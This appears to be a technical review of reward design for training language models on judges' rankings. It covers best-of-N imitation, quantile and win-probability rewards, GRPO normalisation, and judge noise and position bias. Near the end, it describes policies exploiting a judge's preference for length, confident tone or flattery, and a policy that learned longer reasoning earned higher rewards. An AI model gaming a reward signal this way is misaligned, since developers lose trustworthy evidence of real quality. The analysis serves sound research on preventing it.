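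Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, train Gemma models to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling in this way, so that the model doesn't have to generate $N$ responses each time someone uses it. Their loss combines KL divergence in both directions, and they report better results than other methods of reinforcement learning from human feedback on several benchmarks. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) also trains a model to imitate best-of-$N$ sampling. It shows that best-of-$N$ and ordinary alignment training produce distributions that belong to a common class.

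### Which curve makes the best use of the KL penalty?

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a finding that best-of-$N$ strikes an optimal balance between win rate and KL divergence. This is very nearly true. Best-of-4 has a KL divergence from the reference policy of $\log 4-\frac34=0.636$, and its responses beat a random reference response 80.0% of the time. Exponential tilting with the same divergence wins 80.4% of the time. Tilting must do at least as well because a linear reward maximises the average quantile for a given KL divergence, and the average quantile is the win rate against the reference policy.

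The table compares these two policies with a third, which results from $f(t)=t^7$. This is the average winner-only reward a response would get if its seven siblings all came from the reference policy. I chose $\beta$ so that all three policies have a KL divergence of 0.636.

| Reward | $\beta$ | Beats one reference response | Beats all of seven | Share of responses from the reference's worse half |
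|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\log t$ (best-of-4) | 0.333 | 80.0% | 36.4% | 6% |
| $t$ (exponential tilting) | 0.203 | 80.4% | 39.5% | 8% |
| $t^7$ (winner only) | 0.300 | 75.5% | 45.5% | 21% |

The winner-only reward does best at what it rewards, which is beating all seven other responses, but a fifth of its policy's responses still come from the worse half. That looks like a poor trade for a chatbot that gives one answer to each question, but it may be a good one when users generate many responses and keep the best. Rewarding only the best response in a group is not the same as training a policy to imitate best-of-$N$. The log-quantile reward discourages bad responses most strongly because it goes to minus infinity at the bottom of the ranking.

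When the KL penalty is weak, these differences shrink. Nearly all of the policy's responses come from the top of the reference distribution, where any smooth curve is close to a straight line, so only the curve's slope at $t=1$ matters. Changing that slope has the same effect as changing $\beta$. Matrenok and colleagues prove a version of this for increasing curves that are finite at the top. At a KL divergence of 1.84, that of best-of-16, both best-of-16 and exponential tilting win 94.1% of comparisons with the reference policy.

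### When the ranking moves with the policy

The analysis above requires quantiles under a fixed reference policy. Stored anchors estimate these, but a ranking of siblings gives quantiles under the current policy, which change after every update. The reward for a given response can therefore change during training, and the same formula can lead to a different final policy.

The log-quantile reward shows how large the effect can be. Suppose training has produced a policy equivalent to best-of-$M$ from the reference. A response at quantile $t$ under the reference is at quantile $t^M$ under this policy, so its reward is now $M\log t$. Training on that reward until it converges, with the KL penalty towards the original reference still in place, gives best-of-$M'$, where

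$$M'=\frac{M}{\beta}+1$$

With $\beta=1/3$ and quantiles under the reference policy, training stops at best-of-4. If the quantiles are updated after each round, the policy moves from best-of-4 to best-of-13, best-of-40 and best-of-121. In this idealised setting, the penalty stops this growth only if $\beta$ is greater than 1. BOND deliberately uses a similar compounding effect by imitating best-of-$N$ relative to a moving anchor policy. For example, if two responses are each the best of two, the better one is the best of four.

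Even spacing is better behaved, because its rewards have a limited range. Let $F(t)$ be the quantile under the trained policy of a response whose quantile under the reference is $t$. At equilibrium, the density $F'(t)$ must be proportional to $e^{F(t)/\beta}$, which gives

$$F(t)=-\beta\log\big(1-(1-e^{-1/\beta})\,t\big)$$

With $\beta=0.203$, this policy beats the reference 80.4% of the time, as often as the policy trained on fixed quantiles. But its KL divergence is 0.859 instead of 0.636. It makes the very best responses 28 times as likely as the reference policy does, compared with five times for fixed quantiles. Also, 14% of its responses are from the worse half, compared with 8% for fixed quantiles. When the policy competes with itself, it gets rewarded for separating its best responses from its good ones, which hardly matters for beating the reference.

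Without any KL penalty, the final policy depends even less on the curve. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *Listwise Policy Optimization* that if each update multiplies a response's probability by $e^{R/\tau}$ and rescales, then $t$ updates multiply it by $e^{tR/\tau}$. Here $R$ is a fixed reward and $\tau$ sets the step size. The policy therefore concentrates on the responses with the highest reward, and any increasing curve leads to the same limit. The curve still affects the path to that limit and the policy that results if training stops early, as it does in practice.

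Qu and colleagues also explain that, for a group of responses the current policy has just written, the policy gradient points towards a target distribution in which each response's share is proportional to $e^{A_i}$. After GRPO's rescaling, evenly spaced rewards for eight responses give a target of 36% for the best, 24% for the next and 2% for the last. The winner-only mapping gives a target of 75% for the winner and 3.6% for each of the others. One update moves the policy only a small distance towards the target, but repeated winner-only updates would narrow the range of responses much faster than updates with evenly spaced rewards.

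### Win probability or log-odds

So far, the curve has applied to a response's overall place or quantile. A program can also transform each comparison before it combines them. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, study an objective that covers several ways of doing this:

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\succ y')\big)\big]-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

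Here $\mu$ is a fixed policy that supplies the opponents, $\tau$ sets the strength of the KL penalty, and $\Psi$ is any non-decreasing function. If $\Psi$ leaves the probability unchanged, the reward is the average win rate against $\mu$. The other natural choice is the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a win are the difference between two hidden scores, so the reward is the response's own score minus a constant. Ordinary training on a scalar reward model or on fitted Bradley-Terry scores therefore optimizes the log-odds version of this objective.

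The two versions differ sharply for near-certain wins. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the probability but 2.3 to the log-odds, about as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that such a large increase in log-odds may be undesirable, since the response was already almost certain to win.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference policy and $\mu$ each give them equal probability. The table shows how often the best policy gives the preferred response when $\tau=1$.

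| Chance that the preferred response wins | With log-odds | With win probability |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 57% |
| 99% | 99% | 62% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 62% |
| 100% | 100% | 62% |

In the last row, the log-odds are infinite, so the policy never gives the other response. Raising $\tau$ makes no difference, because no finite penalty can offset an infinite reward. With win probabilities, the rewards of any two responses differ by at most 1, so training can change the odds between them by a factor of at most $e^{1/\tau}$, which shrinks as $\tau$ rises.

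People's true preference probabilities are rarely exactly 0 or 1, but vote shares in small samples often are. If a judge prefers one response 80% of the time, eight votes will be unanimous in its favour in 17% of cases, and a single vote is always unanimous. Converting these unanimous vote shares to log-odds would produce infinite rewards from noise. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that standard training with a reward model avoids the problem in practice because the model doesn't fit the preferences perfectly, so its scores stay finite. Direct Preference Optimization lacks this protection because it has no reward model.

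A log-quantile reward is also unbounded, but only at the bottom. It can push a bad response's probability toward zero, but with $\beta=1/(N-1)$ it can never make a good response more than $N$ times as likely as it was under the reference policy. If the quantile is estimated from a few stored responses, some estimates will be zero, and zero has no logarithm. With three stored responses, this happens to a quarter of the reference policy's own responses. The estimate therefore needs a minimum value, and the choice of that minimum affects the shape of the reward curve.

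### Evidence on the choice of values

No published experiment appears to train the same policy on the same rankings and change only the value of each rank. The closest evidence is a remark by Matrenok and colleagues that $\log t$ did slightly worse than $t$ in preliminary runs. They give no figures and leave the choice of curve to future work. They point out that curves with nearly the same theoretical optimum can perform differently because training rarely reaches the optimum.

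QRPO's main results couldn't show much about the curve anyway. QRPO estimates each quantile as the share of stored responses that a new response equals or beats, and its best chat models used only one stored response per prompt on one data set and three on the other. With one stored response, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1, so every finite increasing curve gives just two values. QRPO did well in these tests. After training on the data set with one stored response, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a length-adjusted win rate of 50.6% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 49.2% for the best of three other methods. But those methods also use different loss functions, so the comparison is weak evidence about quantile rewards on their own.

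Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested win probabilities against Direct Preference Optimization, but only on small artificial problems with a few possible actions. *Tournament-GRPO* is closer to everyday use. It compares round-robin win rates with knockout points, which give the top ranks a larger share of the reward. But the two methods also differ in which responses the judge compares, so a difference in results could come from either the reward values or the choice of comparisons.

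Researchers have more experience with this choice in evolution strategies. Wierstra and colleagues write that their choice of utilities "has not been crucial to performance", provided that the utilities depend on rank and never rise as rank gets worse. They mention a straight line as one alternative. *Efficient Natural Evolution Strategies* calls the choice arbitrary and treats it as a setting to tune, but reports that rank-based curves worked best on various problems. Neither paper has a table comparing rank-based curves. Their algorithms also search for good inputs to a mathematical function, which usually returns a reliable value, whereas a judge may put the wrong response first. Such a mistake matters more with a top-heavy curve, where swapping the first two places changes the rewards most.

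Testing these formulas directly on language models would need no new judging method, because a program can apply any of them to the same ranking. But each formula would need several runs. In *Tournament-GRPO*, the results of single runs with similar tournament settings differed by up to nine points, which could easily hide the effect of changing the formula.

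## What does group normalisation do to a ranking?

Whatever values a developer gives the ranks, GRPO rescales them before using them. Subtracting the group's mean removes any constant added to every reward, and dividing by the standard deviation removes any constant factor. If a strict ranking has evenly spaced values, a response that ranks above $b$ of the $N$ responses therefore always gets the advantage

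$$A_b=\frac{b-\frac{N-1}{2}}{\sqrt{(N^2-1)/12}}$$

For eight responses, the advantages are ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22, whether the rewards run from 8 to 1, from 0.7 to 0 or from 1 to −1. (With $N-1$ in the standard deviation, as in *RankBuffer*, the advantages are ±1.43, ±1.02, ±0.61 and ±0.20.) The top advantage rises only slightly with group size, from 1.34 with four responses to 1.63 with 16.

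*GOPO* (2026) skips the normalisation. It sorts responses by a reward model's scores, discards the scores and assigns evenly spaced advantages from 2 to −2. For eight responses, these advantages are 1.31 times those GRPO computes from a ranking.

Only the shape of the mapping survives. The table shows the advantages that result from four of the mappings in the previous section.

| Place | Evenly spaced | Average knockout points | Upper half only | Winner only |
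|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.53 | 2.32 | 1.96 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 1.09 | 0.61 | 1.18 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.14 | 0.39 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 0.22 | −0.21 | −0.39 | −0.38 |
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.46 | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| 6 | −0.65 | −0.64 | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| 7 | −1.09 | −0.80 | −0.78 | −0.38 |
| 8 | −1.53 | −0.96 | −0.78 | −0.38 |

Normalisation makes the squares in each column add up to 8, apart from rounding, so the mapping affects only how that total is divided among the responses. The winner's share is 29% with even spacing and 88% with the winner-only mapping.

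### Do the gaps match differences in quality?

Wang and colleagues require the gap between two rewards to be proportional to the gap in quality between the responses:

$$r_i-r_j\propto q_i-q_j$$

Here $q_i$ is the true quality of response $i$. The paper proves that if the rewards satisfy $r=bq+d$ for some positive $b$, the advantages are the same as if the true qualities had been the rewards. It argues that win counts naturally meet this condition.

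How well this works depends on how noisy the judge is. Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds and four responses have the hidden scores in the table, with three close together and one far behind.

| Hidden score | Advantage from hidden scores | Advantage from expected win counts | Advantage from an even ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 1.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.44 | −0.45 |
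| −1.0 | −1.73 | −1.72 | −1.34 |

Expected win counts reproduce the ideal advantages almost exactly. When two scores differ by a small amount $d$, the better response wins with probability about $\frac12+\frac d4$, so expected wins rise in proportion to the score. The match gets worse when gaps are large enough to make wins nearly certain. Win counts from a single round robin are also much noisier than their expected values.

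An even ranking meets the requirement only if the responses are evenly spaced in quality. In the example, it discourages the third response, which is almost as good as the first. A perfectly consistent judge always produces an even ranking, and majority voting pushes win counts towards an even ranking.

The requirement may not matter much in practice. If the sibling runs followed the pseudocode of Wang and colleagues, which rewards each response's position in a sorted list, their rewards were evenly spaced and still beat token probabilities. The anchor runs kept the actual win counts and did only about a point better than the sibling runs, and the two sets of runs also differed in other ways.

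### The same force for every prompt

The requirement also applies only within one prompt. The factor $b$ can differ between prompts, so two groups can get the same advantages even if the qualities in one differ a tenth as much as in the other. Suppose the policy writes eight almost identical thank-you notes for one prompt and, for another, eight explanations of a tax rule that range from excellent to plainly wrong. With a strict ranking, the best response to each prompt gets an advantage of 1.53 and the worst gets −1.53.

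Rewards for checkable answers behave differently. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that when rewards are 1 or 0, the GRPO update for one prompt (leaving out clipping and the KL penalty) is exactly

$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for right and wrong responses, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of eight, $\sigma$ is 0.5 if four responses are right, 0.33 if one is right and 0 if they are all right or all wrong. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44% of groups of eight would fall into this last category on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured solve rates.

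A strict ranking never gives every response in a group the same reward, so every group contributes to the update. This helps if the judge can see real differences between the responses. If there are no real differences, the order is arbitrary, and normalisation makes the resulting noise as large as a real signal. Random updates cancel out on average, but if half the prompts in a batch are like this, half of the batch's total squared advantage is noise. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar problem for pointwise scores that bunch together.

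*RankBuffer* plots the advantages at training step 191 and finds that they form distinct levels when responses are ranked but cluster when responses are scored pointwise. It describes the distinct levels as a richer signal. However, a strict ranking would produce the same levels even if the judge ordered the responses at random, so the plot isn't evidence that the levels reflect real differences between the responses.

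### Dropping the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing by each group's standard deviation, $\sigma$, gives questions unequal weights. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, removes the division. Bay and Yearick show that, for rewards of 1 and 0, this replaces $\sigma$ in the update with $\sigma^2$. A group with one right answer in eight has 44% of the weight of an evenly split group without the division, compared with 66% with it.

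With a strict ranking, removing the division by the standard deviation scales every advantage by the same constant. Eight evenly spaced rewards from 0 to 1 always have a standard deviation of 0.33, so the advantages become about a third as large and run from 0.5 to −0.5. This triples the weight of the KL penalty relative to the reward, but prompts are still weighted equally.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a large difference with pointwise scores. In the *RankBuffer* experiments, policies trained on such scores averaged 53.1 over four benchmarks with GRPO and 45.7 with Dr. GRPO, which omits this division. This may be because tightly bunched scores give very small advantages without it, so the policy did not move far enough in the 200 training steps.

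### Giving unclear rankings less weight

A developer can let the strength of the update vary by allowing ties. If the judge ties all eight responses, every advantage is zero. Partial ties are less helpful under GRPO because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the judge ranks one response first and ties the other seven, the winner gets 2.65, well above the 1.53 it would get in a strict ranking, even if its lead is slight. If the developer skips the division and gives tied responses the average value of their places, the winner gets 0.5 and the others get −0.07 each. The total squared advantage is then a third of what a strict ranking would give under the same scheme.

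Ties can also hide real differences, as they seem to have done when *RankBuffer* skipped local ranking, and some judges rarely declare them.

Another remedy is to use average win probabilities. In a round robin of eight, a consistent judge produces win counts with a standard deviation of 2.29. If the judge guesses on every pair, the standard deviation is about 1.32 with one vote per pair and 0.47 with the average of eight votes. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, guesses would therefore produce advantages about 58% or 20% as large as those from a clear ranking. The division makes them equally large, so averaging doesn't solve the problem on its own. Eight votes per pair also take 224 judge calls per group, and averaging won't help if the judge consistently prefers one of two equally good responses.

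A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* describes as the usual practice in reinforcement learning. This keeps the size of the updates stable while letting a clear ranking count for more than an unclear one. Using the batch's standard deviation instead of each group's makes no difference if no ranking has ties, because all groups then have the same spread.

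Developers can also skip prompts whose responses have no clear order. Decoupled Clip and Dynamic Sampling Policy Optimization (DAPO), another variant of GRPO, discards groups in which all rewards are equal, but a strict ranking never makes all the rewards equal. In a round robin, the program could instead skip a prompt if the judge's verdicts contain too many cycles. With a listwise judge, the program could request two rankings, shuffling the responses in between, and skip the prompt if the rankings disagree too much.

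Skipping groups with no clear order wastes the responses the policy has already written for them. If 44% of groups were skipped, filling a batch would take about 1.8 times as many groups. The benefit may be small. DAPO averaged 53.4 on the pointwise scores in *RankBuffer*, compared with 53.1 for GRPO, and DAPO also makes other changes to GRPO.

### The best of a bad group

None of these remedies deals with a group in which every response is bad. A strict ranking of eight responses gives four of them positive advantages, whatever their quality. *CoRPO* (2025) describes a similar problem with graded rewards, such as a judge's scores for tasks that have right answers. A failed response gets a positive advantage whenever it scores above the group's average, which is common early in training and on difficult tasks. *CoRPO* argues that training should never reinforce a failed response.

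This rule makes more sense for wrong answers than for weak essays. If a policy can't yet write a good essay, making its least bad essays more likely is a reasonable way to improve. But a wrong answer that the judge finds more convincing than the others may be no closer to the right one.

An absolute gate can enforce the rule. The judge, or a program if the task allows it, checks whether each response meets a minimum standard, and a failing response's advantage is capped at zero. Niu and colleagues limit advantages in much the same way. If all eight responses fail, the top four get zero and the other four keep their negative advantages. Training then makes some bad responses less likely without reinforcing any particular alternative. For open-ended tasks, the gate needs a pointwise judgment, which brings back some of the calibration problems that led developers to use rankings, but deciding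 whether a response passes should be easier than grading it out of ten.

### Adding other rewards

Scale matters again if a developer adds another reward before normalising. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into computer programs, points out that the reward with the highest variance can then dominate the advantages, even when the others have substantial weight.

In the runs where the policy reasons before answering, Wang and colleagues multiply the win count by a factor $\alpha$ and add 1 point for correct formatting. The table shows how $\alpha$ changes the balance between the two in a group of eight responses. The last column assumes that the ranking is strict and that one response breaks the format for reasons unrelated to its rank.

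| $\alpha$ | Wins worth as much as the format point | Share of reward variance due to format |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 89% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 8% |
| 1 | 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.02% |

Because no response can win more than seven comparisons, a badly formatted response always gets a lower reward than a well-formatted one at the paper's setting of $\alpha=0.1$. If the only badly formatted response wins all seven, its advantage is −1.93. With $\alpha=1$, its advantage is 1.24, so training reinforces the formatting error.

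These figures support the earlier explanation that results worsened when the factor $\alpha$ rose above 1 because the wins outweighed the format reward. Unstable normalisation, the explanation Wang and colleagues prefer, can't apply to the win counts alone, because their proof shows that a constant factor leaves the advantages unchanged. The format explanation is still an inference, and it assumes that the experiment used a policy that reasons first, because the other policies get no format reward. A developer could test it by repeating the experiment without the format reward. If the explanation is right, changing $\alpha$ should then make no difference.

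*GDEPO* (2026) also proves that when a correctness reward is combined with other rewards, a correct answer can get a negative advantage. Suppose seven of eight answers are correct and earn 1 point each, and the judge's ranking adds between 0 and 1 to each answer's reward. Even if the judge ranks the wrong answer last, the two lowest-ranked correct answers get advantages of −0.40 and −0.15. Discouraging them may be acceptable if the other correct answers are much better, but not if the ranking among correct answers is arbitrary.

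Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, normalise each reward separately before adding them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,N})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{k,1},\dots,r_{k,N})}$$

Here $r_{k,i}$ is reward $k$ for response $i$, and $w_k$ is its weight. The method then normalises the weighted sums across the whole batch. If one of two responses is better on two binary rewards, its lead before this step is twice as large as if it were better on only one. GRPO gives the same advantages in both cases.

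With this method, $\alpha$ would have no effect on a ranking, and the developer would set the balance through $w_k$. But the penalty for a formatting error would depend on how rare the error is. If one response in eight breaks the format, its format advantage is 3.02 below the others', compared with a gap of 2 if half break it. With equal weights, the top-ranked response of eight would get $1.53-2.65=-1.12$ before the batch step if it had the only formatting error.

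Liu and colleagues tested the method by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools. One reward, from −3 to 3, measured whether the calls were correct, and the other was 1 for the right format and 0 otherwise. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
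| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

Removing the division by the standard deviation is harmless when a strict ranking is the only reward, but here it stopped the model from learning the format. This is probably because groups differing only in format had small advantages compared with groups differing in correctness. GDPO did better than GRPO here but worse in the *RankBuffer* experiments with pointwise scores, where it averaged 48.6 to GRPO's 53.1. Neither paper tested GDPO with a ranking.

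Changing the reward weights may not be enough to prioritise one reward over another. In mathematics training, Liu and colleagues found that lowering the weight of a length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many responses were too long. Giving the length reward only to correct answers had a larger effect. With GDPO, this change raised accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of responses over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%.

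A ranking makes it simple to set priorities without choosing a scale. The program can rank every response that breaks the format below all those that follow the format, keep the judge's order within each set, and then assign the usual evenly spaced values. The advantages are again ±1.53, ±1.09, ±0.65 and ±0.22. However, a response that would have ranked last anyway gets no lower an advantage for breaking the format, and if all eight responses break it, four still get positive advantages.

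## How do the judge's errors and biases enter the reward?

The formulas that turn verdicts into advantages treat wrong verdicts the same as right ones. The effect of the judge's mistakes on training depends mainly on whether they are random. Random mistakes slow learning, but mistakes that consistently favour one kind of response teach the policy something the developer didn't want.

### Random mistakes

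Suppose every verdict is right with probability $q$, whichever two responses the judge compares. A response with a true win rate of $F$ keeps a share $q$ of the wins it deserves and also gains a share $1-q$ of the comparisons it should have lost. Its expected observed win rate is therefore

$$qF+(1-q)(1-F)=(1-q)+(2q-1)F$$

As long as $q$ is above one half, a response's expected number of wins rises with $F$, so the responses keep their order on average. The gaps between them are multiplied by $2q-1$. In a round robin of eight with $q=0.8$, neighbouring responses are 0.6 wins apart on average instead of 1. The best response averages 5.6 wins instead of 7, and the worst averages 1.4 instead of 0.

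Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO widens these gaps again, but it also amplifies the noise. In this example, chance accounts for about 37% of the variance in win counts, and a response's win count has a correlation of about 0.79 with its true rank.

The same error rate affects other schedules differently. The last column of the table is the average gap between the best and worst responses divided by the standard deviation of that gap, so a higher number means a clearer signal. The stored reference and the anchors are all between the worst and best responses in quality.

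| Schedule, $q=0.8$ | Comparisons | Expected score of the best | Expected score of the worst | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stored reference | 8 | 0.8 of 1 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| One knockout bracket | 7 | 1.95 of 3 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| Four knockout brackets | 28 | 7.8 of 12 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| Round robin | 28 | 5.6 of 7 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| Eight stored anchors | 64 | 6.4 of 8 | 1.6 | 3.0 |

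A single bracket is unreliable because the best response has to win three matches in a row. With a 0.8 chance of winning each match, it wins the bracket with probability $0.8^3=0.51$, and one time in five it loses in the first round and gets no points. Four brackets use as many comparisons as a round robin and separate the best response from the worst almost as well.

Judges are more reliable on some pairs than others. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, which has a reference verdict for every pair. The judges agreed with the reference on 60–69% of pairs when swapping the order of the two responses left their verdict unchanged, but only on 47–51%, about chance, when the swap changed it. Such mistakes do little harm if the two responses are about equally good, but on JudgeBench the judges were missing differences that the reference verdicts record.

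Even greedy decoding (a temperature of zero) doesn't make a judge fully repeatable. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran identical comparisons ten times with fixed settings and found that one judge had a flip rate of about 2.9% per item. At that rate, repeating a round robin of eight responses would change roughly one verdict.

### What voting can and cannot fix

Repeated votes reduce this kind of error. In related runs by Wang and colleagues, eight votes per comparison raised the AlpacaEval2 score from 36.4 to 37.8 with the smaller judge and from 38.7 to 40.0 with the larger one. The eight-vote runs also used the adjustment for cycles, which may account for part of the gain.

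The anchor runs are a cleaner test because only the number of votes changed. The AlpacaEval2 score rose from 35.8 to 37.5 with the smaller judge and from 39.4 to 41.3 with the larger one. Across all six combinations of policy and judge and all five benchmarks, 28 of 30 scores went up, by an average of 1.2 points. Many of these gains are too small to trust individually, but chance is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge in parallel while the policy trained, so making eight times as many judge calls lengthened training only from 10.6 to 11.8 hours.

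Voting removes only the errors that differ from one run to the next. Suppose a judge is right in 90% of runs on four pairs out of five. The fifth pair sets a rambling answer against a short, better one, and there the judge is right in only 30% of runs. A single verdict is then right 78% of the time on average. Unlimited votes raise accuracy only to 80%, because the judge becomes always right on the first four pairs but always wrong on the fifth, where a single verdict was wrong 70% of the time.

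Votes can also share errors because of how the developer collects them. Wang and colleagues query the judge several times "under identical inputs". If the two responses also appear in the same order each time, all eight votes contain the same position bias. Taking four votes in each order would require the same number of queries.

### Position bias

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) had three small judges compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts disagreed in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B, 44.4% for Qwen3-4B and 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) instead measured how far the win rate of the response shown first was from one half, across 21 judges. The gap was 19.2 percentage points for Qwen3 8B and 0.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reasoning models and the strongest general models had less bias than small, cheap ones.

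A judge can do well on the second measure but badly on the first if it favours the response shown first on some questions and the one shown second on others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini mostly preferred the response shown first on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with no overall preference for either position. Yet position had a statistically significant effect on 24 of the 29.

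The direction of a model's bias can also change from one task to another. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of those 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used SummEval, a data set of summaries, the same model favoured the second response in 273 of the 329 cases that showed position bias. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second in 794 of its 908 such cases and the first in only one. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's bias on one task and subtract it on another.

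The ranking methods handle the judge's position bias in different ways. Wang and colleagues randomly place each response first or second, so no response benefits on average, but the bias adds noise to the verdicts. For example, if the judge always picks the first of two equally good responses, random placement makes each equally likely to win.

Zhang and colleagues have the judge score each pair of responses in both orders, then add each response's two scores. If both responses deserve 7 points and the judge gives an extra point to whichever comes first, the scores are 8–7 in one order and 7–8 in the other, so both total 15 and the bias cancels out. This works less well near the top of the scale, where a response that already has full marks can't gain a point.

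The shuffling that Yang and colleagues use in *Tournament-GRPO* works like random placement, so it helps mainly when they repeat the tournament.

A round robin can balance how often each response goes first better than random placement does, without extra judge calls. With eight responses, random placement puts each one first in 3.5 of its seven comparisons on average, with a standard deviation of 1.3. A fixed schedule can guarantee that each goes first three or four times. NVIDIA's ring, in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, gives each response two comparisons and places it first in one and second in the other. If going first adds a constant to a response's score, every response's average in the ring rises by the same amount, which GRPO subtracts.

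When every response is compared with the same stored reference and always occupies the same slot, position bias helps all the responses equally. But if they are in the first slot and the judge favours it as much as Qwen3 8B did, a response that is exactly as good as the reference wins 69% of the time. In a group of eight such responses, all eight win 5% of the time, compared with 0.4% for an unbiased judge, so more groups are wasted.

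Judging both orders also shows which verdicts to ignore. If the judge's verdict changes after a swap, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, but they don't show which, so a developer loses little by calling the pair a tie. To avoid doubling the number of calls, the developer could try to predict from one order whether the verdict would change in the other. *Will the Judge Flip?* trained linear probes to do this, which are simple classifiers that read the judge's internal activations. The probes beat a baseline that used the other information available from the same call. A developer with access to the judge's activations could then repeat only the comparisons that seem likely to flip during a training run.

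Grading responses one at a time doesn't necessarily avoid position bias. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) treats grading as choosing from a list of options, where the judge may favour a grade because of its place in the list. It studies a remedy that rotates the options until each grade has appeared equally often in every place.

### Length and style

The program sets the order in which the judge sees the responses, so a developer can make each response appear in each position equally often. No schedule of comparisons can balance length or style this way, because they are part of the responses themselves.

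Even a slight bias in the judge matters, because averaging over many prompts cancels most of the random error but leaves the bias. Suppose eight responses are equally good and the judge picks the longer of any two 55% of the time. The longest response wins 3.85 comparisons on average and the shortest wins 3.15. Win counts vary by about 1.3 from chance alone, so the difference would be hard to notice in a single group. But GRPO gives the longest response an average advantage of about 0.26 and the shortest about −0.26. Over 1,000 prompts, the standard error of each average is only about 0.03. The same applies to a slight preference for headings, a confident tone or flattery.

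Voting strengthens this bias. With nine votes per comparison, the longer response wins 62% of the time instead of 55%. With unlimited votes it always wins, and the judge ranks the group purely by length.

The choice of opponent affects how long the judge's length bias keeps pushing the policy toward longer responses. When responses are compared with others sampled for the same prompt, the longest has an advantage no matter how long they have all become. With stored anchor responses as opponents, extra length stops raising the reward once the policy beats nearly all of them.

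It is hard to tell how much of a judge's preference for longer responses is a bias. *Reliability without Validity* measures length bias as the correlation between the difference in the responses' lengths and the judge's verdict. But longer responses are sometimes better, so an unbiased judge could show this correlation too.

### Controlling length

Responses can also get longer for reasons unrelated to the judge's preferences. When NVIDIA trained the model in *Nemotron 3 Nano*, response length rose quickly, but mostly in the reasoning before the answer, and the judge is not shown that reasoning. The policy had apparently learned that longer reasoning earned higher rewards, even on prompts that needed little of it.

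NVIDIA's remedy adjusts each reward according to how the response's length compares with the rest of its group. For reasoning of length $\ell_i$, the program computes

$$w_i=1-\frac{\ell_i-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

so the shortest gets 1 and the longest 0. It subtracts the group's average, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the base reward. It then does the same for the length of the answer. The response with the shortest reasoning gets a further 0.5 if its base reward is in roughly the top fifth of the group, and so does the response with the shortest answer.

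The adjustment can reverse the judge's ranking. For example, four responses might have base rewards of 4.25, 4, 3.75 and 3.5, with reasoning and answer both getting longer in equal steps from the lowest-ranked response to the highest. Their adjusted rewards, in the same order, would be 3.75, 3.83, 3.92 and 4. The result is the same whether the longest response is three times as long as the shortest or only 30 tokens longer, because the formula rescales any range of lengths to run from 0 to 1.

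NVIDIA reports that verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy, and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* uses the same adjustment. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this adjustment against their own method in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, using a scalar reward model for the quality scores. They tuned each method to shorten responses by about the same amount, then measured how much of the quality gain from reinforcement learning remained.

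| Policy | Method | Reduction in length | Quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | NVIDIA's adjustment | 31.6% | 74.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | Weng and colleagues' method | 32.4% | 102.0% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | NVIDIA's adjustment | 31.5% | 68.3% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Weng and colleagues' method | 31.9% | 98.4% |

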